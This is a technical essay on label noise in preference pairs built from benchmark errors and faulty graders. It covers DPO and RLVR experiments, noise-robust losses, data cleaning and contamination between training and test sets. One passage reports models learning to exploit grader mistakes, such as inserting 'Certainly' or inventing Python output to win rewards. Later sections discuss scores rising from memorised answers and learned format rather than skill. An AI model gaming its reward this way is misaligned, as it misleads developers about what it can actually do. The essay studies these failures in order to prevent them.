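Suppose a benchmark misprints the reference answer to the pens question as 53. A perfect grader then accepts the one sample that ends in 53 and rejects the other seven, which gives seven pairs. Five are reversed, with 53 chosen over the correct answer, 43. The other two, with 53 chosen over 77, are tied because both answers are wrong.

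### What each mistake does to the pairs

A false rejection by the grader produces tied pairs in which both answers are right, and a false acceptance produces tied pairs in which both are wrong. A wrong reference answer produces reversed pairs. The table shows the total number of pairs that the eight samples produce under each mistake.

| Mistake | Pairs | Sound | Tied, both right | Tied, both wrong | Reversed |
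|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grader rejects "forty-three" | 16 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grader accepts 53 as well as 43 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Both grader mistakes | 15 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Reference misprinted as 53 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

If tied pairs count as wrongly labelled, the noise rate is 25% for the false rejection, 17% for the false acceptance, 47% for both together and 100% for the misprint. The same noise rate can affect training differently depending on whether the noisy pairs are reversed or tied. A reversed pair pushes the model in the opposite direction to the sound pairs, while a tied pair pushes it in a direction unrelated to arithmetic. The effects of tied pairs would cancel over many pairs if their directions were random, but they don't cancel when a strict grader always prefers digits to words.

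### Random flips in DPO pairs

Most experiments on noisy pairs take an existing preference dataset and swap the labels of some pairs at random. These swaps weaken training without changing its direction. At the first update every pair has the same weight, so a reversed pair cancels a similar pair that is correctly labeled. If a share ε of the labels is reversed, the average gradient is 1 − 2ε times its value with clean labels, or 80% at ε = 0.1 and 20% at ε = 0.4.

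The balance changes as training goes on. Suppose the model has reached a margin M in favour of the right answer on many similar pairs. The sound pairs now have weight σ(−M), while the reversed ones have the larger weight σ(M), because DPO concentrates on pairs that the model seems to rank wrongly. The two pushes balance when (1 − ε)σ(−M) = εσ(M), which gives

$$M=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

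This margin falls from 2.20 at ε = 0.1 to 0.41 at ε = 0.4, so the model still prefers the right answer, but less strongly. The calculation assumes that the pairs are similar enough for the gradients from correct and reversed pairs to cancel. On a small dataset, a model can instead memorise the reversed labels one by one.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, using a small model, Pythia-2.8B, and Anthropic's collection of about 170,000 helpful and harmless dialogues. They measured how often the trained model ranked held-out pairs correctly, meaning the chosen answer had gained more probability than the rejected one.

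| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 63.6% | 62.3% | 61.3% | 58.5% | 55.2% |

Guessing would score 50%, so flipping 10% of the labels removed a tenth of the model's advantage over guessing, and flipping 40% removed more than three-fifths. The baseline is low partly because the original labels also contain mistakes.

Flips that depend on the content of a pair can do more damage. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) simulated them in *When Human Preferences Flip*. Their formula gave each pair a flip probability based on features such as the lengths of its answers. They reversed every pair with a probability above 0.8, and adjusted the formula to reach the flip rate they wanted. With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels reversed this way, Pythia-1B's ranking accuracy fell from 68.2% to 51.9%, close to guessing.

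That is twice the drop that Wu and colleagues measured at the same rate, but the models and datasets differ, and the dataset matters a great deal. On HH_Golden, where the chosen and rejected answers are easy to tell apart, ranking accuracy fell from 98.9% to 58.6%. But ranking accuracy is a poor guide to how much noise harms the answers a model writes. On UltraFeedback, a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to the pre-DPO model's answers 67.0% of the time with clean labels and 64.4% of the time with 40% of labels flipped. On HH_Golden, that rate fell from 87.0% to 26.9%.

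### Comparisons from an unreliable judge

Flipped labels in real data come from judges that misunderstand something. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, produced such errors by having a small model supervise a larger one. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model to write solutions, and a classifier built on the same small model to pick the better of two answers. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate the small model's solutions, and ran several rounds of DPO on pairs of the larger model's own answers, labelled by the classifier.

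DPO gave little or no improvement, and sometimes made the model worse. The same happened with other combinations of models and tasks, including database queries and safe instruction-following. On GSM8K, the researchers then replaced the classifier with an oracle that compared each answer with the true one, and DPO improved the same starting model. The earlier failure therefore came from the poor comparisons rather than from the poor solutions the model had learned from.

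When a benchmark's reference answers and grader are reliable, they serve as the oracle. The experiment is therefore a warning more about labelling pairs with a weak judge than about building pairs from benchmark errors in general.

A smaller β gave better results with oracle labels but worse results with the classifier's labels, where DPO helped only within a narrow range of large β values. A large β limits the damage from wrong labels, but it also prevents the large changes the model needs to unlearn its mistakes.

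Ye and colleagues found a better use for the same comparisons. They split the training solutions in two, trained a model on each half and had it write new solutions for the other half. They replaced an old solution when the classifier preferred the new one, changing up to 15% of the data per round. Then they trained a fresh model to imitate the improved set. A wrong comparison spoils only one solution, and the data still improve as long as the judge is right more than half the time. The method beat DPO in all four combinations they tried, and also when human workers made the comparisons, with at most a minute for each. A developer with only a weak judge could likewise use it to choose solutions for supervised fine-tuning.

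### Random and systematic errors

More is known about wrong labels in RLVR, where three papers from 2026 seem to contradict one another. One calls an imperfect grader good enough, another calls noisy data destructive, and the third reports outcomes ranging from a short delay to complete collapse.

The third paper, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes random from systematic grader errors, which resolves most of the conflict. Errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if they depend on the question or on something in the answer, such as its format or a particular word. A model can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error, but not a random one.

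The favourable result concerns random errors. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python exercises. For each group of answers to the same exercise, they inverted all the test results together with a set probability p. Inverting the verdicts on the eight pen answers would change the scores of the right ones from +0.375 to −0.375 and those of the wrong ones from −0.625 to +0.625. Each answer's average score is therefore 1 − 2p times its clean score, the same factor as for flipped preference pairs.

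On 90 held-out exercises, the clean run passed an average of 89.0% of tests. The average stayed within 1 percentage point of that at noise rates up to 20%, was 2 points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. The smaller differences are within the uncertainty, since the confidence interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Two details limit what follows from this. The researchers chose which verdicts to invert anew each time an exercise came up, so no exercise had permanently wrong verdicts. Also, inverting individual answers did more harm than inverting whole groups. At a 10% inversion rate, the best score was 86.4% with individual inversions and 89.1% with group inversions, compared with 90.0% without noise, though only two runs used individual inversions. When a language model predicted the test results instead, the best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter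 grader and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one. Plesner and colleagues caution that the two graders differ in the number and kind of errors they make.

The unfavourable result concerns reference answers that stay wrong throughout training. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined an earlier finding that a model could learn mathematics almost as well from wrong references as from correct ones. The supposedly wrong references were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a grader had rejected, but many were right because the problem had several valid answers or the grader missed an equivalent form. Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the data for this reason, which left 12,769 problems.

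The same model scored 9.0% lower on Math500 when trained on the remaining wrong references than when trained on clean ones, and 8.5–10% lower on competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. As the share of wrong references rose from 10% to 100%, the average drop in accuracy grew steadily from 1.5% to 9.8%.

These references were particularly harmful because they were the model's own mistakes. The model could easily reproduce them, and received on average 149% more reward than on clean data. Human errors were also harmful. Zhu and Kang checked 600 questions from BIRD, a benchmark in which models write database queries, and corrected 372 of the reference queries. Training on the uncorrected versions gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones, depending on the model.

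Egashira and colleagues compared types of error by training models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and building specific mistakes into an otherwise perfect grader. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. Rejecting every correct answer that used a common equation layout had the same effect, because the model stopped using that layout and kept learning.

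Systematic false acceptances were worse. When the grader accepted answers that were only close to the right number, the model learned to give such answers, and almost every answer then earned a reward. The model stopped improving below the level reached with clean training. The same happened when the grader accepted anything containing the word "Certainly". When the accepted word was "python", the model began to write Python-like code and invent the code's output. Its accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with clean training, according to the survey by Gupta and Joshi. Even a grader that rarely makes a mistake at first can cause such a collapse, because the model learns to provoke that mistake.

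Gupta and Joshi use the same distinction to reconcile the first two papers. Random inversions mostly slow learning, while wrong references that match the model's own errors teach it those errors. The harm from random errors also depends on their type. In one experiment they cite, training with a clean grader gave a score of 20.8, compared with 16.0 when the grader's errors were mostly false rejections and 14.6 when they were mostly false acceptances, although the theory predicted equally strong learning from both noisy graders.

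### What carries over to fixed pairs

All three papers used RLVR, so applying their results to fixed preference pairs is an inference. There are reasons to expect both smaller and larger effects with fixed pairs.

A model that trains on pairs built in advance can't find a grader's weaknesses by trying new answers. If the grader accepts any answer containing the word "python" but only one sample in a thousand contains it, few pairs will reward the word. This makes a sudden collapse less likely, at least in a single round. If the developer then samples new answers from the trained model and grades them with the same faulty grader, the next set will contain more pairs that reward the word.

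A wrong label that stays fixed, however, is wrong every time the model sees it. Random errors in fixed labels can cancel across pairs but not over time, whereas the errors that Plesner and colleagues redrew could cancel over time.

Pair-building also selects for the more harmful wrong references. If the reference answer to the pens problem were misprinted as 48, it would produce no pairs, because none of the eight samples ends in 48. References that are wrong at random mostly produce no pairs, unless the developer adds the reference solutions as chosen answers. The wrong references that do produce pairs agree with the model's own errors, like those that Zhu and Kang tested.

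### Losses for a known flip rate

If a developer knows that a share ε of the labels is reversed, they can adjust the loss to account for it. The DPO loss at margin M is $\mathcal{L}(M)=-\log\sigma(M)$. Swapping the labels changes the sign of the margin, so the loss for the opposite label is $\mathcal{L}(-M)$.

The model predicts that the chosen answer is truly better with probability σ(M). The recorded label agrees with the truth with probability 1 − ε, so the predicted probability of the recorded label is (1 − ε)σ(M) + εσ(−M). The negative logarithm of this is a loss for noisy labels, and because −log is convex, it can't exceed the weighted average of the two DPO losses:

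$$-\log\left[(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(M)+\varepsilon\sigma(-M)\right]\le(1-\varepsilon)\mathcal{L}(M)+\varepsilon\mathcal{L}(-M)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}$$

The right-hand side is conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023. At the margin of 1.5 from the earlier example, $\mathcal{L}(1.5)=0.201$ and $\mathcal{L}(-1.5)=1.701$. With ε = 0.1, the conservative DPO loss is 0.9 × 0.201 + 0.1 × 1.701 ≈ 0.351.

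This loss is lowest at a margin of log((1 − ε)/ε), or 2.20 for ε = 0.1, and training pushes the margin back down if it goes higher. That limits how confidently the model can learn any single label, but it doesn't remove the effect of the flips. Averaged over random flips, conservative DPO gives the opposite of the true label a weight of 2ε(1 − ε), compared with ε for ordinary DPO. At ε = 0.4, the conservative DPO weight is 48%, which leaves almost no preference for the right answer.

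Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, looked for a loss whose average over random flips equals the DPO loss on clean labels. If it has the form $a\mathcal{L}(M)+b\mathcal{L}(-M)$, the two requirements are

$$(1-\varepsilon)a+\varepsilon b=1,\qquad(1-\varepsilon)b+\varepsilon a=0$$

Solving them gives robust DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\mathcal{L}(M)-\varepsilon\mathcal{L}(-M)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

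At a margin of 1.5 and a flip rate of ε = 0.1, the corrected loss is about 0.014 for a correctly labeled pair and 1.889 for a reversed pair, whose recorded margin is −1.5. The average over flips is 0.9 × 0.014 + 0.1 × 1.889 ≈ 0.201, which equals the clean DPO loss.

Conservative DPO and robust DPO change the weight on a pair's gradient in opposite directions. In DPO, that weight is σ(−M), which is 0.182 at a margin of 1.5. With ε = 0.1, conservative DPO subtracts ε, leaving 0.082, and robust DPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε), giving 0.307. Robust DPO therefore increases the weight on every pair, including the reversed ones, and relies on the sound pairs to outnumber them. The added term doesn't shrink as the margin grows, so the loss has no minimum. It falls below zero at a margin of about 1.55 and keeps falling. Any likelihood displacement could continue for as long as training does.

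Noise also increases the amount of data needed. In the theoretical analysis by Chowdhury and colleagues, which assumes a simplified model, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels. The factor is 1.6 at ε = 0.1 and 25 at ε = 0.4.

They tested the loss by training GPT-2 large to continue film reviews positively, using a sentiment classifier as the ground truth. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment, then flipped 40% of the 10,000 training labels at random. The table compares the result with those of Wu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues. The first row shows the average classifier score, which was 0.99 for DPO trained on clean labels. The other rows show ranking accuracy.

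| 40% of labels flipped | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, film reviews | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| At random, Anthropic dialogues | 55.2% | 55.3% | 57.1% |
| By content, UltraFeedback | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% |
| By content, HH_Golden | 58.6% | 60.9% | 56.8% |

Robust DPO assumes that labels are flipped at random. It did best when this was true and worst when the flips depended on content. When only 10% of labels were flipped based on content, it still beat DPO on both datasets, so moderate violations of the assumption seem tolerable.

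### Why one flip rate doesn't fit benchmark errors

Benchmark errors cluster by item and by format. Suppose 100 questions each produce the same mix of answers as the pens question, and two of them have a misprinted reference answer, such as 53. The 98 sound questions give 1,470 correct pairs. The other two give 14 pairs, of which ten are reversed and four tied. Overall, 0.7% of the pairs are reversed, but the rate is 71% on the two misprinted questions and zero on the rest. Setting ε in robust DPO to the overall rate, 0.007, would barely change training on any pair.

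A strict grader's errors also cluster on questions whose answers can take several forms. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which a rule-based grader's failures on eight answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53, though part of this may reflect the difficulty of each question. Sampling more answers to an affected question therefore mostly repeats the mistake.

The single rate also cannot account for ties. Neither "43" nor "forty-three" is the better answer, so the recorded label and its opposite are both wrong. A tied pair needs a loss that does not push the model toward either answer.

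### Correcting pairs one at a time

Several methods estimate during training which labels are wrong. The simplest gives less weight to pairs whose label conflicts with the model's ranking. Dr. DPO, from Wu and colleagues, multiplies each pair's weight by $\sigma(M)^{1/\beta'}$, divided by the average of this quantity over the batch, where M is the pair's margin and β′ is a setting that defaults to 1. If two pairs have margins of 1.5 and −1.5, ordinary DPO gives the second 4.5 times as much weight as the first. Dr. DPO gives them equal weight when β′ = 1, and gives the first more weight when β′ is smaller.

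With 40% of the preference labels randomly flipped, Dr. DPO ranked 58.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 55.2% for DPO. GPT-4 preferred the Dr. DPO model's answers to the dataset's chosen ones 61.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% when no labels were flipped. Reversing labels shouldn't improve a model, so chance or GPT-4's judging must account for several points of these win rates.

Flipping-aware DPO, from Xu and colleagues, estimates a separate flip probability $\varepsilon_x$ for each pair and puts it into the exact noisy-label loss:

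$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\left[(1-\varepsilon_x)\sigma(M)+\varepsilon_x\sigma(-M)\right]$$

At a margin of 1.5 and $\varepsilon_x$ = 0.1, the loss is 0.282. If $\varepsilon_x$ is 0.5, the loss no longer depends on the margin and the pair has no effect, which is the right treatment for a tie. Above 0.5, the loss trains the model towards the rejected answer. A logistic regression estimates $\varepsilon_x$ from the answers' lengths, how predictable they are under the model, and the size of the margin. After a warm-up, training alternates between this estimator and the language model.

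With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped according to content, this method ranked 70.8% of the pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% for DPO. The test suits the method because a logistic formula also generated the flips. The researchers gave the estimator only length as a feature to make the match less exact, but nobody knows whether real labelling errors follow such a formula. In benchmark pairs, a misprinted reference has little to do with the length of an answer. Better features might be the share of samples that disagree with the reference and whether a second grader gives the same verdict.

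*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) treats each pair as a mixture of clean, flipped and tied cases.

1. It computes the pair's margin M, subtracts a running average of recent margins and divides by their standard deviation. Call the result z.
2. It gives the three cases the scores $\log w_{\text{clean}}+z/\tau_1$, $\log w_{\text{flip}}-z/\tau_1$ and $\log w_{\text{tie}}-|z|/\tau_2$, where the developer sets each $w$ and $\tau$. A high z supports the label, and a low z contradicts it.
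3. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. It mixes three losses with those weights: $\mathcal{L}(M)$ for a clean pair, $\mathcal{L}(-M)$ for a flipped one and $\mathcal{L}(-|M|)$ for a tied one. The last is lowest when the margin is zero.

Training starts with ordinary DPO because early margins contain little information. After that, the correction applies only to the extent that one of the three cases clearly dominates.

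The researchers randomly flipped 5–30% of UltraFeedback's labels and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the data with PLC-DPO and Dr. DPO. They then used a reward model to compare each trained model's responses with those of a model trained with DPO on the unflipped data. PLC-DPO won 67% of comparisons at 5% flips and 62% at 30%, while Dr. DPO fell from 51% to 34%. Small differences mean little, because the test had only 80 prompts and PLC-DPO's best result, 71%, came at 20% flips.

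The flip case matters most. Removing it lowered the average win rate over four tests from 59.0% to 51.6%, while removing the tie case lowered it to 57.6%. PLC-DPO detects ties only weakly. On a separate dataset with several human judgments per pair, its average tie weight was 0.081 when people agreed and 0.100 when most of them called a tie. Even so, when Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the training pairs with pairs of equally rated answers, PLC-DPO's lead over DPO more than doubled.

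It may also overestimate how many labels are flipped. With only 5% of labels flipped, the total weight on the flip case was 26.5%. UltraFeedback also has natural errors, which may explain some of the excess, but the formula could also cause it. Because z measures a pair's margin against the average, a pair can look flipped even when the model ranks it as labelled. For example, if margins average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, a pair with a margin of 0.5 has z = −1.5. Even if every pair were labelled correctly, those the model learns most slowly would still count partly as flips.

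### Cleaning the pairs before training

A developer can avoid these problems by fixing the labels first. Gupta and Joshi found that rechecking the labels was the only remedy that had worked for wrong references in RLVR. Methods that adjust the gradient for a known error rate, even when given the true rate, failed on references that matched the model's own mistakes.

Checking everything by hand is expensive, so many developers use automatic filters. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 of them in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Some use GPT-4o to score both answers. Others use reward models, either trained on the dataset itself or combined in a committee of six public models that vote on each label. The rest apply rules of thumb, such as how much a prompt helps to predict its answer. Most filters come in two versions, one that removes suspect pairs and one that swaps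 their labels. Yeh and Li trained Llama3-8B with DPO on each cleaned version of four preference datasets, then used another reward model to score the trained models' answers.

| Method | Anthropic dialogues | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, swap | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
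| Committee majority, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Committee majority, swap | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Whole committee, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |

Removing the pairs that most of the committee disagreed with gave the best score on all four datasets. Ten of the 13 methods did worse than no cleaning on UltraFeedback, and eight did so on HelpSteer2.

Removing pairs usually beat swapping their labels, winning 16 of 20 comparisons (five methods on each of the four datasets). If the filter is wrong about a pair, removing it loses one example, while swapping its labels creates a reversed pair. Swapping a tied pair doesn't help either. PLC-DPO did gain from its flip case, but it reverses pairs gradually and only when its estimate is clear.

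The scores call for some caution because a committee of reward models chose the data and another reward model scored the results, so they may share biases that have little to do with quality. When GPT-4o judged the results, majority removal was best on only one of the four datasets. Training also seems to have been unstable, since on PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that the whole committee rejected halved the score, while majority removal, which dropped those pairs and many more, raised it by a third.

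All four datasets contain preferences between conversational replies. On arithmetic, reward models can prefer a fluent wrong solution to a right one, so a committee of them would remove some of the pairs that reject fluent mistakes, and these pairs are among the most useful. A second grader that compares both answers with the reference is a better filter for tied pairs, but it can't find pairs reversed by a wrong reference because it would repeat the mistake.

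### When a method discards hard but correct pairs

Automatic methods look for pairs with labels to which a model assigns low probability. The probability can be low because the label is wrong or because the question is hard, and how often each is the reason depends on the noise rate. For example, a filter that flags 80% of reversed pairs and 10% of correct ones will flag more correct pairs than reversed ones if fewer than one in nine pairs are reversed.

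| | 2% reversed at first | 30% reversed at first |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged pairs that are reversed | 14% | 77% |
| Noise rate after removing flagged pairs | 0.5% | 8.7% |
| Noise rate after swapping their labels | 10.2% | 13.0% |

In noisy human preference data, most of the pairs the filter flags are mislabeled. But in a carefully checked benchmark with 2% noise, six out of seven flagged pairs are correctly labeled, and swapping the labels of all flagged pairs would make the data five times as noisy. Removing the flagged pairs lowers the noise rate in both cases, but on the benchmark it discards about 11% of the data, mostly pairs that are hard but correctly labeled.

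Real filters are less accurate than this on hard questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a model that judged answers without a reference. It rejected 49.0% of the correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems, but 0.6% on the easiest. Using it to check chosen answers would remove about half of the correct pairs from the hardest problems, where the model being trained has the most to learn.

Methods that rely on the margin will misclassify correct pairs as flipped when those pairs go against a common pattern. Every margin is zero at the start, so after the warm-up a pair's margin mostly shows whether training on the other pairs has helped or hurt it. Suppose most pairs teach the model to subtract when someone gives pens away, but a few come from questions like "Mira gave away 17 pens and has 43 left. How many did she have?", where the chosen answer adds and the rejected one subtracts. The common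 pairs push the margins of the rare ones below zero, and a method that reverses pairs with negative margins would train the model to answer 26 instead of 60. Cho and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that the margin can mislead when the model and its frozen starting copy share systematic errors. A developer who collects a model's mistakes is deliberately collecting questions on which it has such errors.

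Counting accepted answers doesn't separate the two cases either. The misprinted pens item has one accepted answer and seven rejected ones, and so does a hard question that the model gets right once in eight tries. Agreement among the rejected answers is a better clue. Five of the seven rejected answers to the misprinted item are 43, whereas wrong answers to a hard calculation are more likely to differ from one another. But a common misconception can also make most of a model's answers agree, so agreement on an answer that differs from the reference justifies having someone check the item, but not automatically removing or reversing its pairs.

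## Whether the trained model is better or only scores higher

After a developer trains the model on the cleaned pairs, it usually scores higher on the benchmark. It may have memorised the answers to the items in the pairs, or learned the answer format that the grader accepts, writing "43" where it used to write "forty-three". It may also have improved at similar questions, such as other word problems about packs and gifts, or at a wider range of tasks, such as working out a household budget.

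Different tests distinguish these outcomes. In the table, "graded for meaning" means a person or another grader accepts a correct answer in any form.

| What the model learned | Items in the pairs | Unseen items, same benchmark | Unseen items, graded for meaning | Related benchmark, graded for meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to particular items | Rises | No change | No change | No change |
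| The answer format | Rises | Rises | No change | No change |
| Skill on similar items | Rises | Rises | Rises | No change |
| Skill on other tasks | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises |

Training usually improves the model somewhat and also raises its score for other reasons. Suppose scores rise by 16 points on the items in the pairs, 10 on unseen items, 6 on the unseen items when a person grades them, and 2 on a related benchmark. Then about 6 of the 16 points came from memorised answers, 4 from learning the format, 4 from skill limited to this kind of question, and 2 from broader skill. These figures are rough, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and a model that already scores 95% has little room to improve.

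### Gains on seen and unseen items

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) ran most of these tests in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They split a benchmark in half and trained Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to imitate a stronger model's worked answers to one half. They then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. Some runs used exact copies of the items, while others used semantic duplicates, which are reworded or altered versions that require the same solution.

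| Training items | Before training | Trained half | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories), exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3% → 27.7% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles), exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1% → 49.5% |
| MBPP (short Python exercises), exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3% → 49.2% |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3% → 67.0% |

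When trained on exact copies of MBPP, the model mostly memorised the answers. When trained on MuSR, it did equally well on both halves, so memorised answers can't explain the gain. It may have learned the format or how to solve this kind of puzzle, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. The related benchmark for MuSR is also a weak test, because the model scored only slightly above the 24% expected from guessing. Only semantic duplicates of MBPP helped on a related benchmark, HumanEval, which is another set of Python exercises.

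The researchers also tested a more realistic share of duplicates, replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with semantic duplicates of half of MuSR, four for each item. Three models trained on this mix scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than the same models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse during training.

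These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so the effect sizes may differ for preference pairs. But a developer who builds pairs from half a benchmark is deliberately doing what Spiesberger and colleagues simulated. A gain on the other half would show that the model had learned something beyond the trained items, but not that it reasons better in general.

### Why an item in the pairs can no longer measure the model

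The trained items are excluded from the final test because the model may have memorised them and because the developer picked them after the model got them wrong. Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 questions correctly 62.5% of the time, as it does the pens question. In one run it gets about 375 wrong. If the developer gives it those 375 again without training, it will get about 234 right. A developer who had trained the model between the two runs could easily credit the training with all 234.

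Choosing the best of several trained models also exaggerates improvement. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, trained five copies of a model on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, changing only the random seed. They counted a problem as covered if a model solved it at least 10% of the time. Picking the best of the five models for each problem seemed to cover 11.3 percentage points more problems than the best single model. When they picked the models using half of the answers and measured coverage on the other half, the advantage fell to 2 points. The five models' average scores ranged from 35.5% to 37.6%, so a gain of a point or two from a single training run could be chance.

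A developer therefore needs three groups of items: one for building pairs, one for choosing settings and models, and one for the final test. It is best to split the items before looking for errors.

Splitting the data by item keeps each question and all the model's answers to it in one group. Splitting by pair instead would put some of the pens question's fifteen pairs in the training set and others in the test set.

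Grouping questions by source keeps those based on the same passage, diagram or template together. When Cakiroglu and colleagues considered MathVerse, which has five variants of each problem, they kept all five in the same group. For their second experiment, they used MathVista, another collection of visual mathematics problems, after removing the items that overlapped with Geometry3K.

Training and test questions from different sources can still be near-duplicates, and the usual searches for shared text miss many of them. *Tulu 3* (2024) counts a test question as overlapping with a training question if shared runs of eight tokens cover more than half of the test question. *Optimsyn* (2026) describes a stricter search that looks for identical passages, shared runs of five tokens covering more than 30% of the question, and similar embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning.

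Suppose the training data contain the pens question with different numbers: packs of 10, 6 packs bought and 23 pens given away. The eight-token rule misses the overlap because the two versions share no run of eight words. The five-token rule finds it because they share two runs of five words, "Pens come in packs of" and "pens. How many are left", which cover 10 of the question's 19 words. Neither rule would catch a rewording such as "Omar has five boxes with a dozen pencils in each and hands out 17."

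Spiesberger and colleagues tested several published cleaning methods on semantic duplicates they had found. The best method removed 6.5% of the duplicates of CodeForces problems, and all the methods together removed 10.9%. For MBPP, all the methods together removed 0.6% of the duplicates. The researchers had found the duplicates by using embeddings to select the most similar training examples, then asking a language model whether solving one problem would be enough to solve the other. When they checked the model's answers against human labels, it had correctly identified at least 96% of equivalent problems and wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of unrelated ones. A developer can run the same check on a benchmark of a few thousand items at modest cost.

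The developer can keep the near-duplicates, provided they report the model's score on them separately. A version of the pens question with new numbers, for example, is a good test of skill on similar items.

### Benchmark questions in preference data

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) notes that UltraFeedback, the preference dataset in many of the experiments described earlier, took some of its prompts from TruthfulQA. UltraFeedback's developers searched for runs of 13 tokens shared with three test sets and removed 48 examples, according to *UltraFeedback* (2023). They did not check other benchmarks thoroughly and advised users to do so.

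Lambert, posting as natolambert, warned in the Hugging Face thread *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA* that the overlap between the two datasets probably inflated scores. He named Zephyr-7b-beta as one of the models trained on UltraFeedback. A maintainer asked for a list of affected models but later closed the thread for inactivity.

In the one direct test, training on TruthfulQA prompts alone did not raise the model's TruthfulQA score. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that UltraFeedback contained 811 TruthfulQA prompts, almost all of the benchmark's 817 questions. After DPO on those pairs alone, a 13-billion-parameter model's truthfulness score went from 56.6 to 55.7. Training on some 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs without the TruthfulQA prompts raised it to 69.3. The contamination is well documented, but there is no good evidence that it inflated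 scores. One explanation is that the chosen responses were selected by GPT-4's ratings, not by TruthfulQA's reference answers. Another is that 811 pairs may be too few to change much. The experiment also didn't test the effect of mixing those pairs with the rest of the data.

*Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports a similar result for RewardBench, a test of reward models. Some RewardBench prompts had entered the training pairs, but the scores rose after the developers removed the affected pairs and retrained. Pairs built from benchmark errors leak more of the benchmark than these datasets did, because the benchmark's reference answer determines which response is chosen.

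The overlap still makes some results harder to interpret. Rao and colleagues, for instance, planted errors in UltraFeedback answers and saw large gains on TruthfulQA. Unless they used a cleaned version of the dataset, they trained on some of the test questions.

Newer preference data look cleaner, at least by the searches that developers use. *SmolTulu* (2024) reports that the pairs used in Tülu 3 had overlaps of 0.61% with TruthfulQA, 2.72% with PopQA (a set of factual questions), and none with GSM8K. But Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates of every MBPP problem and 76% of CodeForces problems in Olmo 3's training data, which its developers had also cleaned. Its preference data contained some of both. Its reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test set, an error that the developers have since fixed. Those copies weaken the ZebraLogic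 result above, since the model had already seen many of the supposedly unseen puzzles.

### When one grader both trains and tests the model

Separate items don't help if the same faulty grader labels the pairs and scores the test. If a model is right on a share $a$ of questions, and the grader rejects a share $f$ of right answers and accepts a share $g$ of wrong ones, the measured score is

$$\text{score}=a(1-f)+(1-a)g$$

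Only a rise in $a$ is an improvement, but training can also change $f$ and $g$ by changing how the model writes. With the strict grader that rejects "forty-three", the eight pen answers have $a$ = 5/8, $f$ = 1/5 and $g$ = 0, so the score is 50%. If the pairs teach the model always to use digits, $f$ falls to 0 and the score rises to 62.5%, although the model still gets three of the eight sums wrong. The score will also rise on unseen questions without any rise in $a$.

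Cakiroglu and colleagues found a fault of this kind in their own study. Their grader didn't remove a typeset degree sign, so it marked 62° wrong when the reference answer was 62. They regraded 57,600 stored answers with the corrected grader, and 237 verdicts changed, all from wrong to right.

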